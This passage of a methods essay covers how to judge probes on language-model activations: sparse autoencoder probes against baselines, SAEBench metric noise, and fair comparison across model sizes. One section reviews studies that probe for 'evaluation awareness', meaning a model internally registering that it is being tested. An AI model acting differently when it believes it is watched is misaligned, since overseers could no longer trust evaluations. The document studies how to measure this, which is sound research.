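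Benjamini–Hochberg suits claims about a whole survey, such as how many features a model represents. Bonferroni is safer for singling out one feature from a long list, but it requires many shuffles when the p-values come from shuffled labels. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so correcting for 157 features takes at least 3,139 shuffles per feature.

### Do sparse autoencoders improve probes?

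Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues argued that meaningful latents should at least help with a real task. They chose probing, and expected SAEs to help most when training data is scarce or poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to go wrong. They therefore tested four difficult regimes:

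| Regime | What they varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method on validation data |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positives | Best method on validation data |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One logistic probe against one SAE probe |
| Shifted text | Eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations | One logistic probe against one SAE probe |

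The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The five ordinary methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic probes on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference, and they used SAEs of three sizes.

Their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", copies the choice a practitioner faces:

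1. Train the five ordinary methods, choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and choose again by the same rule.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

Choosing methods by their test scores favours whichever side had more attempts. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh describe being misled this way. SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the advantage disappeared when the method was chosen by validation score.

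With plentiful, balanced data, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. There were six SAE probes and five ordinary methods, so we would expect about 62 if all eleven were interchangeable. Average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were available. Adding a candidate can lower the test score only when the rule picks a worse method based on validation data, so in those 14 cases the SAE probes' validation scores must have been somewhat too high by chance, on average.

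The conclusion was the same in all four difficult regimes. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with scarce data or unequal classes, and did worse than logistic regression with wrong labels or shifted text. The results for the first three regimes also held on Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence on shifted text is the most limited because it comes from eight datasets and one model.

### How a stronger baseline removed most of the gain

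An earlier Anthropic study, which took each latent's maximum over all tokens, found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the same pooling raised the SAE win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% against a stronger ordinary probe.

This stronger "attention-pooled" probe learns two vectors, q and v, and calculates

score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ).

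The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe reads from it. On tweets labelled as happy or not, for example, the attention-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.851, close to the best pooled SAE probe's 0.853 and well above the ordinary last-token probe's 0.787.

These percentages are imprecise. The paper's text mentions 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46. The three rates correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the stronger baseline removed five wins. The 95% interval for the final rate is roughly 3% to 20%, so SAE probes may still be the best choice for a sizeable minority of tasks.

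### The case for SAEs that remains

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a case against SAEs in general. Probing performance is only a proxy for usefulness. They also note that even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly, because an ordinary probe can learn a combination of those features directly from the activations. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that SAEs found the wrong features. More work on the SAE probes might improve them, but the baselines should then get the same effort.

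The best remaining argument is that SAE latents make a probe easier to inspect. They led Subhash and Josh to the punctuation cue and the doubtful grammar labels discussed earlier. Ordinary probes could reveal both problems, but the researchers found this considerably harder in practice, partly because searchable descriptions of SAE latents already exist. They also suspect that the ordinary method would miss a cue that was only the second or third strongest. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time. They did not measure the time saved in this study, so the evidence for this advantage so far is their own experience.

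Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that recent evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use data with clean labels and little distribution shift. This criticism applies to the standard test on 113 datasets, but much less to the tests with wrong labels and shifted text.

Subhash and Josh first posted about just over 60 datasets under the title "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", which they later changed. The initial result was hopeful, but it became negative with more datasets, selection on validation data and stronger baselines.

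### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight metrics for comparing SAEs and applied them to more than 200. Researchers had mostly judged new designs by how accurately they rebuild activations with a given number of active latents. That measure is a poor guide on its own, because an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory give every activation vector its own latent and rebuild all of them perfectly without explaining anything.

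Four of the metrics matter most here. Sparse probing measures how well a probe can predict a human label from a few latents. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The other two involve setting latents to zero.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so the probe can use gender to predict the profession. The test then zeroes the latents most associated with gender and measures accuracy on balanced data:

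SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − biased accuracy) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − biased accuracy).

If these accuracies are 0.74, 0.62 and 0.92, the score is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe per class, such as one for each of four professions. It zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, then takes the accuracy lost by that class's probe and subtracts the average accuracy lost by the other probes. If that class's probe loses 0.20 and the others lose 0.03 on average, the score is 0.17.

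In an earlier post also called *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) chose not to combine the metrics into one number because that would hide trade-offs. The best number of active latents differed even between SCR and TPP, which are closely related. In the 2025 results, the Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR and TPP. Its training requires smaller nested sets of its latents to rebuild the activations by themselves.

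### How much of a score is noise

Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic. Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable, but a different seed might give a different score. Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, measured this variation in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running six metrics five times each on the same SAE with different seeds. One of the six was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets and was added to SAEBench after publication.

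The minimum reliable difference is how far apart two SAEs have to score, with one run each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If a single score has variance σ², the difference between two has variance 2σ². Five runs give only a rough estimate s of the standard deviation, so the 95% threshold uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, where the critical value is 2.776:

minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

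If the standard deviation were known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77. These are the results for an SAE with about 65,000 latents:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
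| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At TPP's standard setting of ten latents, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula puts it at about 2.27s with three runs per SAE and 1.46s with five. The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula and would make researchers too confident. The noise also varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs.

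Reseeding doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of datasets, because every run uses the same collection. A difference of 0.008 on sae-probes exceeds the reseeding threshold for five latents. But if the difference varies by 0.05 across datasets, its standard error is at least 0.005, and the ranking might change on a new collection.

Chanin credits the reliability of sae-probes to its larger number of datasets and its use of cross-validation to choose the probe's penalty, but did not test the two separately. The usual comparison of 113 datasets with the original version's 5 exaggerates the difference in size, because those 5 supply 35 yes-or-no tasks, while each of the 113 is a single yes-or-no task.

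### Do better SAEs get better scores?

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points from the start of training to the end. Scores on sae-probes rose throughout training. TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents, and SCR scores fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of ten latents.

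Some aspects of an SAE can get worse with training, so falling scores don't prove that a metric is bad. Karvonen and colleagues had found that one known fault, "feature absorption", gets worse with training. In feature absorption, a latent for words that start with S may stop firing on "short" because the latent for "short" already covers it. Testing whether SCR and TPP track quality therefore requires SAEs whose quality is known.

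Chanin got these from a synthetic model with 16,384 known features. Each feature has its own random direction. To produce an activation vector, the model multiplies each active feature's direction by a random strength, then adds up the results and a constant. Trees connect 10,880 of the features, and a feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a pig only if it is a mammal. Some features are much rarer than others.

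Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs and seven sparsity levels. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed each would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. To measure true quality, Chanin matched each latent's direction to a different true feature and averaged the cosine similarities. The table shows the rank correlation between this quality measure and each metric. With 35 SAEs, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of 0.17.

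| Test | 1 latent (probing) or 10 (TPP, SCR) | 4 or 100 | 16 or 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probing for a single rare feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

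Sparse probing did well because its scores tracked quality on features the SAEs should have learned and mostly did not track quality on the rare ones. However, with 16 latents, the test was so easy that it couldn't separate good SAEs from very good ones. Almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP was unrelated to SAE quality at its standard setting, and at every setting it tracked quality better on the rare features than on the common ones. SCR looked acceptable when the test zeroed ten latents, but better SAEs scored lower when it zeroed 500, possibly because a good SAE needs only a few latents for the unwanted attribute, so zeroing hundreds also removes information the probe should keep. Even with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored a perfect one that Chanin built from the true features, which is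 hard to reconcile with SCR as a measure of quality. Chanin advises against using either metric.

In three variants of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and correlations between unrelated rankings of five have a standard deviation of 0.5. The variants also weakened one of the results in favour of sparse probing, because SCR's correlation on single rare features rose to about 0.7 when features were active more often or varied more in strength. The synthetic tests couldn't include the 113 text datasets, so they support sparse probing as a method but not sae-probes in particular.

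### Why similar SAEs are hard to rank

Researchers usually compare small changes to one design. Chanin tested this case by training four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many nested sets of latents each training step used. The metrics had broadly agreed on the order of SAEs with very different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for the four similar versions.

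For each of 34 scores, Chanin then calculated how much of the variation came from the version, the training seed and the checkpoint. In simulations of pure noise, the version's share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Such a strict threshold matters with 34 tests, because a threshold that noise exceeded 2% of the time would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average. The version's share exceeded 0.20 for only seven scores: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL's main score.

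The simulation was too lenient, however, because it treated nine checkpoints from the same training run as independent. The standard test for three runs of each of four versions compares

3 × version's share / seed's share

with a threshold of about 4.1. The ratio is about 10 for sae-probes with one latent and 8 with five, but only 2.9 for RAVEL (0.25 and 0.26 are the two shares). RAVEL's apparent success may therefore be chance.

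The four versions might be equally good, in which case a good metric shouldn't separate them. They do differ in reconstruction error, which ranked them in the same order for all three seeds, but it's unknown whether they also differ in how well they match the model's features. Anyone comparing similar SAEs should train each version several times, because scoring a single SAE repeatedly doesn't measure variation between training runs.

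### What a high probing score means

Sparse probing measures agreement with human labels, which can differ from the features the model uses. In Chanin's example, a model might store the letter L as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. If the two are equally common and half the test examples contain an L, a one-latent probe is only 75% accurate on an SAE that correctly separates them, because the latent misses half the positives. The same probe is 100% accurate on an SAE that wrongly merges them. This may explain why, in the synthetic tests, probing for combinations of features tracked quality much better with 16 latents than with one.

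A latent can also match a concept's labels while responding to something else. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seems to respond to text length, yet it had an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic datasets. On those datasets, a length latent would raise an SAE's score as much as a topic latent would.

Sparse probing also tests only the SAE's encoder, which calculates the latents, and ignores the decoder, which turns them back into activations. When Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent had the wrong direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with a random encoder and a similar number of active latents still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so most of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing doesn't require learned latents. A benchmark that reports sparse probing should also report this random baseline.

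## Comparing models of different sizes and families

Researchers often run the same probes on several models to find out whether larger models represent a feature more clearly or in fewer neurons. Scores usually rise with model size. But a larger model has more layers, wider activations and more neurons to choose from, and each of these can change a score even if the model stores the feature in the same way. Models from different families also differ in their tokenizers and training data.

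### Sparsity and size in the 2023 survey

Gurnee and colleagues studied how many neurons a probe needs in each of seven Pythia models. For every feature and layer, they used adaptive thresholding to reduce the number of neurons from 256 to one. They then averaged the best layer's F1 over the features in each category.

Features for programming languages and facts about people were sparser in larger models, meaning that probes on a few neurons did better. Features for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little with model size. Some of the simplest plain-text features seemed to be sparsest in the smallest models.

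Gurnee and colleagues propose two causes. One is that larger models learn additional, rarer features. On this view, models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves next-token prediction, so even a small model has the most useful ones. That would explain why parts of speech look much the same at every size, while single neurons for facts appear only in larger models.

The other cause is that neurons split. A small model may have one neuron for all tokens in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and words capitalised for emphasis online. Suppose these make up 50%, 30% and 20% of capitalised tokens. The small model's neuron has an F1 of 1. The best single neuron in the larger model has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A probe on all three neurons would score 1. The larger model therefore has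 a lower one-neuron score, even though it distinguishes more kinds of capitalised token.

Sparse-probe scores rise when a larger model learns new features and fall when a feature splits into subtypes, so a flat trend could mean that nothing changed or that the two effects cancelled out. Gurnee and colleagues offer these causes as their interpretation and did not test them separately. One way to test for splitting is to label the subtypes. If single neurons in the larger model detect abbreviations well but capital letters in general poorly, the feature has probably split.

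### Later results across families

Li and Kim compared 25 models from five families. They trained their grammaticality probe on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 contrasts in *BLiMP*. The probe succeeded on 9 contrasts (13.4%) in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, on 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B, and on at least 27 in every other model. It couldn't benefit from quirks of its training set, because the test sentences came from a different collection.

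These two models come from different families, and one is a thousand times larger than the other. In a related experiment on 40 of the contrasts, size explained 59% of the variation in success rates between models, leaving 41% that other differences could explain.

Even when a probe fails, a small model may still be able to distinguish the sentences. All 25 models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability more often than chance. Li and Kim compared this rate with how often the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher. The probe's rate ranged from 13.4 points below the probability rate to 6.9 points above it, and tended to improve with model size. So the success rates partly reflect how well this simple probe works on each model's final layer.

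Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, using six datasets with up to a million labels each. They measured error as 1 − AUROC. One dataset contains true and false factual statements. On this dataset, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). It roughly followed a power law,

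E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86.

Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. At these rates, making a model eight times larger would cut the error by 56% in Qwen3.5 but only 20% in Ministral-3, so the trend in one family doesn't reliably predict the trend in another. Some of the slopes are also uncertain. OLMo-3 had only two sizes, and because a line always fits two points exactly, the fit can't show how reliable its slope is.

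The truth dataset partly measures how much a model knows. For example, one of its statements is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army. A model that never learned anything about Darnell cannot represent whether this is true, however well it represents truth in general.

Probe accuracy doesn't always rise gradually with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover information that the prompt had attached to a particular item. Accuracy was near chance in Pythia 160M and 410M, but between 0.65 and 0.71 in every Pythia model tested from 1B upwards. Results for OLMo-2 looked similar, but the release doesn't include the code that produced them, so readers can't check how the layers were chosen.

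### What else differs between models

Even in one family, several things change with size. These are four of the Pythia models:

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The 1B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has fewer layers. The jump in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* occurs between these two models, so additional layers can't explain it, though additional width might.

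When a study reports the best layer of each model, chance tends to favor deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. In the earlier example with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the best of 32 independent, uninformative layers had an average AUROC of 0.62, while the best of six would average 0.57.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that the individual dimensions of one network don't correspond to those of another. A researcher comparing model families therefore has to train a new probe for each model or learn a mapping between the models.

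Tokenizers also affect comparisons between models. If one tokenizer splits a surname into two tokens and another splits it into four, an average over all tokens gives the surname more weight in the second model. Input formats can vary even within a family. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that the 32B version of OLMo-2 doesn't add the start-of-text marker that the smaller versions do, which changes any average that includes this position.

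Model families also differ in their training text, which for some may include the test data. The Pythia models share their training text, so comparisons among them avoid most of this problem. That makes Pythia good for studying the effect of size, but a result from Pythia alone may depend on that text.

### Two effects of width

Suppose a linear probe has 2,000 training examples with labels zᵢ of +1 or −1. It fits them all if it solves the 2,000 equations

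w · xᵢ + b = zᵢ.

A probe on the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia 6.9B has 4,097 unknowns, including the constant b. A solution then exists for any labels, provided the points are in general position, meaning that no accidental alignment makes the equations contradict each other.

A probe on the 512 dimensions of Pythia 70M has only 513 unknowns. It needs only the right signs, not exact values, so it can still fit some labellings. By a classical counting result, the share of random labellings it can fit equals the chance of getting at most 512 heads in 1,999 tosses of a fair coin, which is less than 1 in 10^100.

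Perfect training accuracy is therefore guaranteed in the larger model, but in the smaller one it would be strong evidence of a real pattern. Held-out scores avoid this problem, but a probe with more weights can still fit more noise, so the penalty on large weights should be tuned separately for each model. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a small subset of models and features, then used the same settings for all of them.

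A k-sparse probe has the same number of weights in every model, but a wider model gives it more neurons to choose from. A search for the best neuron in a layer has 2,048 candidates in Pythia 70M and 16,384 in Pythia 6.9B. Suppose none of them contains information about the feature, their scores are independent, and a researcher selects and scores neurons on the same 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The best neuron's AUROC will average about 0.70 in the small model and 0.73 in the large one. A search through all layers raises these figures to 0.73 and 0.77.

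Scoring the selected neuron on new examples brings both averages back to 0.5. But if the dataset has a surface cue, a larger set of neurons is more likely to include one that responds to it, and that advantage remains on new examples from the same dataset.

Keeping all the neurons and comparing each model with its own control is better than equalising the search by drawing 2,048 neurons at random from the larger layer. If the larger model has exactly one neuron for the feature, seven out of eight such draws will miss it. In one control in the 2023 survey, the probe used k random mixtures of all the neurons. This shows how well k arbitrary numbers predict the feature, but it doesn't correct for the larger search, because it involves no selection.

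### Equal numbers of labels can favour larger models

Wu and Wei also varied the number of labels from 32 to a million. They describe the error with D labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × D₀ / (D₀ + D).

The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and falls towards the floor E(N). D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe has covered half that distance. On the truth dataset, D₀ was 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 for the largest. The formula then gives these AUROCs:

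| Labels | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

A survey with 1,000 labels per feature would find a gap between the small and large models nearly three times as large as the one that remains with a million. Researchers might conclude that the small model barely represents truth, when the information is mostly harder to extract. The larger model's probe needs fewer labels even though it has more weights, so the signal in that model must be much clearer.

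The best type of probe also changes with the number of labels. The figures above are for a probe that reads every layer and token. In Qwen2.5-32B, a simpler probe on the last token did better than this one with fewer than about 9,100 labels and worse with more. A survey that uses only one type of probe and one number of labels can't separate these effects from differences between models.

### Controls that repeat the whole search

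Width and depth can create a trend even in studies that don't use probes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined the claim that language models and vision models represent the world more similarly as they grow. They gave 1,024 matched images and texts to 204 pairs of models. For each pair, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity.

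One of their similarity measures, linear CKA, compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations. Even for unrelated activations, it tends to rise with their width relative to the number of examples. Taking the maximum over layers adds an advantage for deeper models. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once:

1. Shuffle which image belongs to which text, using the same shuffle for every layer.
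2. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the maximum again.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed.
4. Convert the real maximum T into (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or into zero if T is below τ.

For example, suppose a small pair of models has T = 0.40 and τ = 0.30, while a large pair has T = 0.50 and τ = 0.42. Both corrected scores are about 0.14, so the apparent increase disappears.

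In the real data, the correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether the two models agree on which examples are close neighbours. Simulations showed that correcting each pair of layers separately, before taking the maximum, removes only some of the inflation.

For probes, the shuffled-label search described earlier does the same job, as long as the researcher runs it separately for each model.

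### One concept, 36 pairs of prompts

Noël's main subject is "evaluation awareness", or whether a model's activations reflect that someone is testing it. In the usual method, a researcher writes prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, takes the difference between their mean activations as a direction, and measures how well this direction separates a different set of texts. The method doesn't train a probe on labelled examples of the kind being tested. The score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers.

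Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this score increases with model size. Archit Manek (2026) reported that it decreases. To test whether the choice of prompts could explain the disagreement, Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and combined them in all 36 ways, keeping the task text identical.

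Noël scored the 36 directions in four Qwen2.5 models, using 400 texts labelled as testing or deployment. The three directions below share an evaluation framing, in which an oversight team monitors the model:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Ordinary request to an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
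| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

Each correlation comes from only four points, so chance alone could produce a wide range. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent correlations would typically run from about −0.95 to +0.95. The −0.82 in the last row is due almost entirely to the smallest model.

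A better argument is that the trends are repeatable. Noël split the 400 texts in half and calculated the 36 slopes separately on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. More test texts would therefore mostly confirm whatever trend a framing produced in these four models, but that doesn't establish that the trend would continue in other models. The correlations also ranged from −0.62 to above 0.99 in Qwen3 (six sizes) and from −0.84 to above 0.99 in OLMo-2 (four sizes), although 67% and 83% of them, respectively, were positive.

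The directions depended on the framing. Two directions from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged 0.37.

Noël then split the variance in the scores into components, and the model accounted for 0.8% of it. In a separate analysis, Noël included 12 implementations of the method, all consistent with its published descriptions. They differed in which layers entered the maximum, which tokens the average skipped, whether long prompts were cut and how line breaks were encoded. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, changing only the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result. Brain imaging has the same problem. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* describes a study in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same data, used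 70 different workflows and reported different results.

### How well a meaningless direction scores

Noël also measured how high a direction could score without any information about evaluation. Manek had released a set of 204 questions, each in two versions. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the original direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël gave each difference a random sign sᵢ:

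d = (1/204) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

Randomizing the signs destroys the direction's intended meaning but leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the random-sign directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the random-sign directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

They could score this high because the test texts differ greatly on the surface. The "testing" texts are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" texts are real user requests, so a classifier trained on word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Many arbitrary directions pick up some of this difference. Taking the best layer and ignoring the sign raises their scores further.

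The results of Chaudhary and colleagues hold up better. When Noël subtracted the expected gain from choosing the best layer, the correlation with size over their 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the random-sign control on those models, so meaningless directions could also produce a similar trend.

Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the smaller ones scored unusually high, and they cited reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. But the choice of prompts can produce the same pattern. In Noël's experiment, the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones with 18 of the 36 pairs of framings.

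### The generalizability coefficient

Noël's analysis uses generalizability theory, a method for working out how much of a measurement depends on the way it was made. It writes the score of model m with framing w and text sample i as a sum:

score = μ + M + W + I + MW + MI + WI + R.

Here μ is the overall average, M is the model's general tendency to score high or low, W is the effect of the framing, and I is the effect of the text sample. MW is how much a framing raises one model's scores relative to another's, and MI is the same for a text sample. WI is the joint effect of a framing and a text sample on all models, and R is everything else.

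Suppose a study averages over k framings and n text samples and uses the same ones for every model. W, I and WI then shift all the models equally and drop out of the comparison. Averaging k independent terms divides their variance by k, so the variance between the models' average scores is

σ²(M) + σ²(MW)/k + σ²(MI)/n + σ²(R)/(kn).

Only the first term reflects differences that would persist if another researcher used new framings and texts. The generalizability coefficient is its share of the total:

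Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MW)/k + σ²(MI)/n + σ²(R)/(kn)].

It also approximates the expected correlation between the models' scores in two such studies. If it is near 0, the second study would rank the models almost independently of the first.

Noël's figures for Qwen2.5 imply that, if σ²(M) is 1, then σ²(MW) is about 46, σ²(MI) about 3.4 and σ²(R) about 5. Each text sample has about 100 texts. The formula gives:

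| Framings (k) | Text samples (n) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

If a study uses only one framing, adding more texts doesn't reduce the 46 in the denominator, so the coefficient can't exceed 1/47. Using ten framings reduces this term to 4.6.

Researchers often aim for a coefficient of 0.80. With four text samples, the Qwen2.5 scores can't reach it however many framings are used, because the models differ so little. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest. The OLMo-2 models, whose measured differences are larger, would need ten framings.

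These estimates are rough because they depend on the variance between only a few models. The model accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, so the 0.8% figure does not apply to evaluation awareness in general, let alone to probes.

### Trained probes on natural text

Most probes in a survey learn from labelled examples similar to those in the test set, whereas Noël's directions had to transfer from a few framings to very different texts. Noël's method is therefore probably much more sensitive to wording.

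The evidence on trained probes looks more consistent. In Wu and Wei's experiments, larger Qwen2.5 models had lower error on all six tasks, and error on the truth dataset fell with size in all five families. These results suggest that the model accounts for a much larger share of the variance with trained probes, though neither Wu and Wei nor Li and Kim report a generalizability coefficient.

Individual texts also matter more when the texts vary. In Noël's experiment, the direction from a single task text had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from the whole set, because the framing was always the same. With Manek's more varied questions, the similarity was only 0.14. Adding texts should therefore help more in a natural dataset than it did in Noël's.

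The problem of interaction does carry over to trained probes. The dataset takes the place of the framing, since someone has to choose its sources, templates and negatives. For example, one of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed the compliance test in Llama but passed it in Gemma 3 with the same training data. A survey with one dataset per feature has k = 1 for each feature, and adding thousands of examples from the same source won't show whether another dataset would reverse the ranking of the models.

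### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to separate size from family and both from the details of the method. I would set it up as follows:

1. **Compare sizes within families.** Use at least four sizes from each of several families, and report a separate slope for each family. The families should overlap in size. When Noël added SmolLM2, whose models all have less than 2 billion parameters, the coefficient for comparing families rose from almost zero to 0.64, but only because the new family was smaller than the others.
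2. **Match the texts and positions.** Define the place to probe by words or characters, then find the corresponding tokens in each model. Check start-of-text markers, line breaks and prompt formats.
3. **Build several datasets for each feature.** They should have different sources or templates. A pilot study can estimate how many are needed. If σ²(MD) is the variance of the interaction between model and dataset, and the other errors are small, a coefficient of 0.80 requires k ≥ 4σ²(MD)/σ²(M). An interaction twice as large as the variance between models would require eight datasets.
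4. **Vary the number of labels.** Train on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and tune the penalty for each model. If the gap between two models is still shrinking at 10,000, the survey shows which model needs fewer labels, not which has more information.
5. **Separate selection from scoring.** Use the three-way data split described earlier for neurons as well as layers. Also report the score at a fixed relative depth, which doesn't depend on the number of layers.
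6. **Run the controls in every model.** These include the shuffled-label search and the probe on the starting vectors. The word-count classifier needs only one run per dataset. For directions built from pairs of prompts, add the random-sign control.
7. **Publish every score.** Give the score for each dataset, not only for each feature. Release the code, since a written description can leave open choices that change the result.

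If there isn't time for all of this, I would use fewer features and keep several datasets for each. Fifty features with one dataset each can show that a model tends to do better across a benchmark, but a claim about how size affects a particular feature needs more than one dataset for that feature.

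## Testing how a feature is stored and whether the model uses it

In sparse probing surveys, the best single neuron often predicts a feature poorly while a probe on several neurons predicts it well. These scores are consistent with the model storing the feature in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that two simpler arrangements can also produce them.

### Union, composition and superposition

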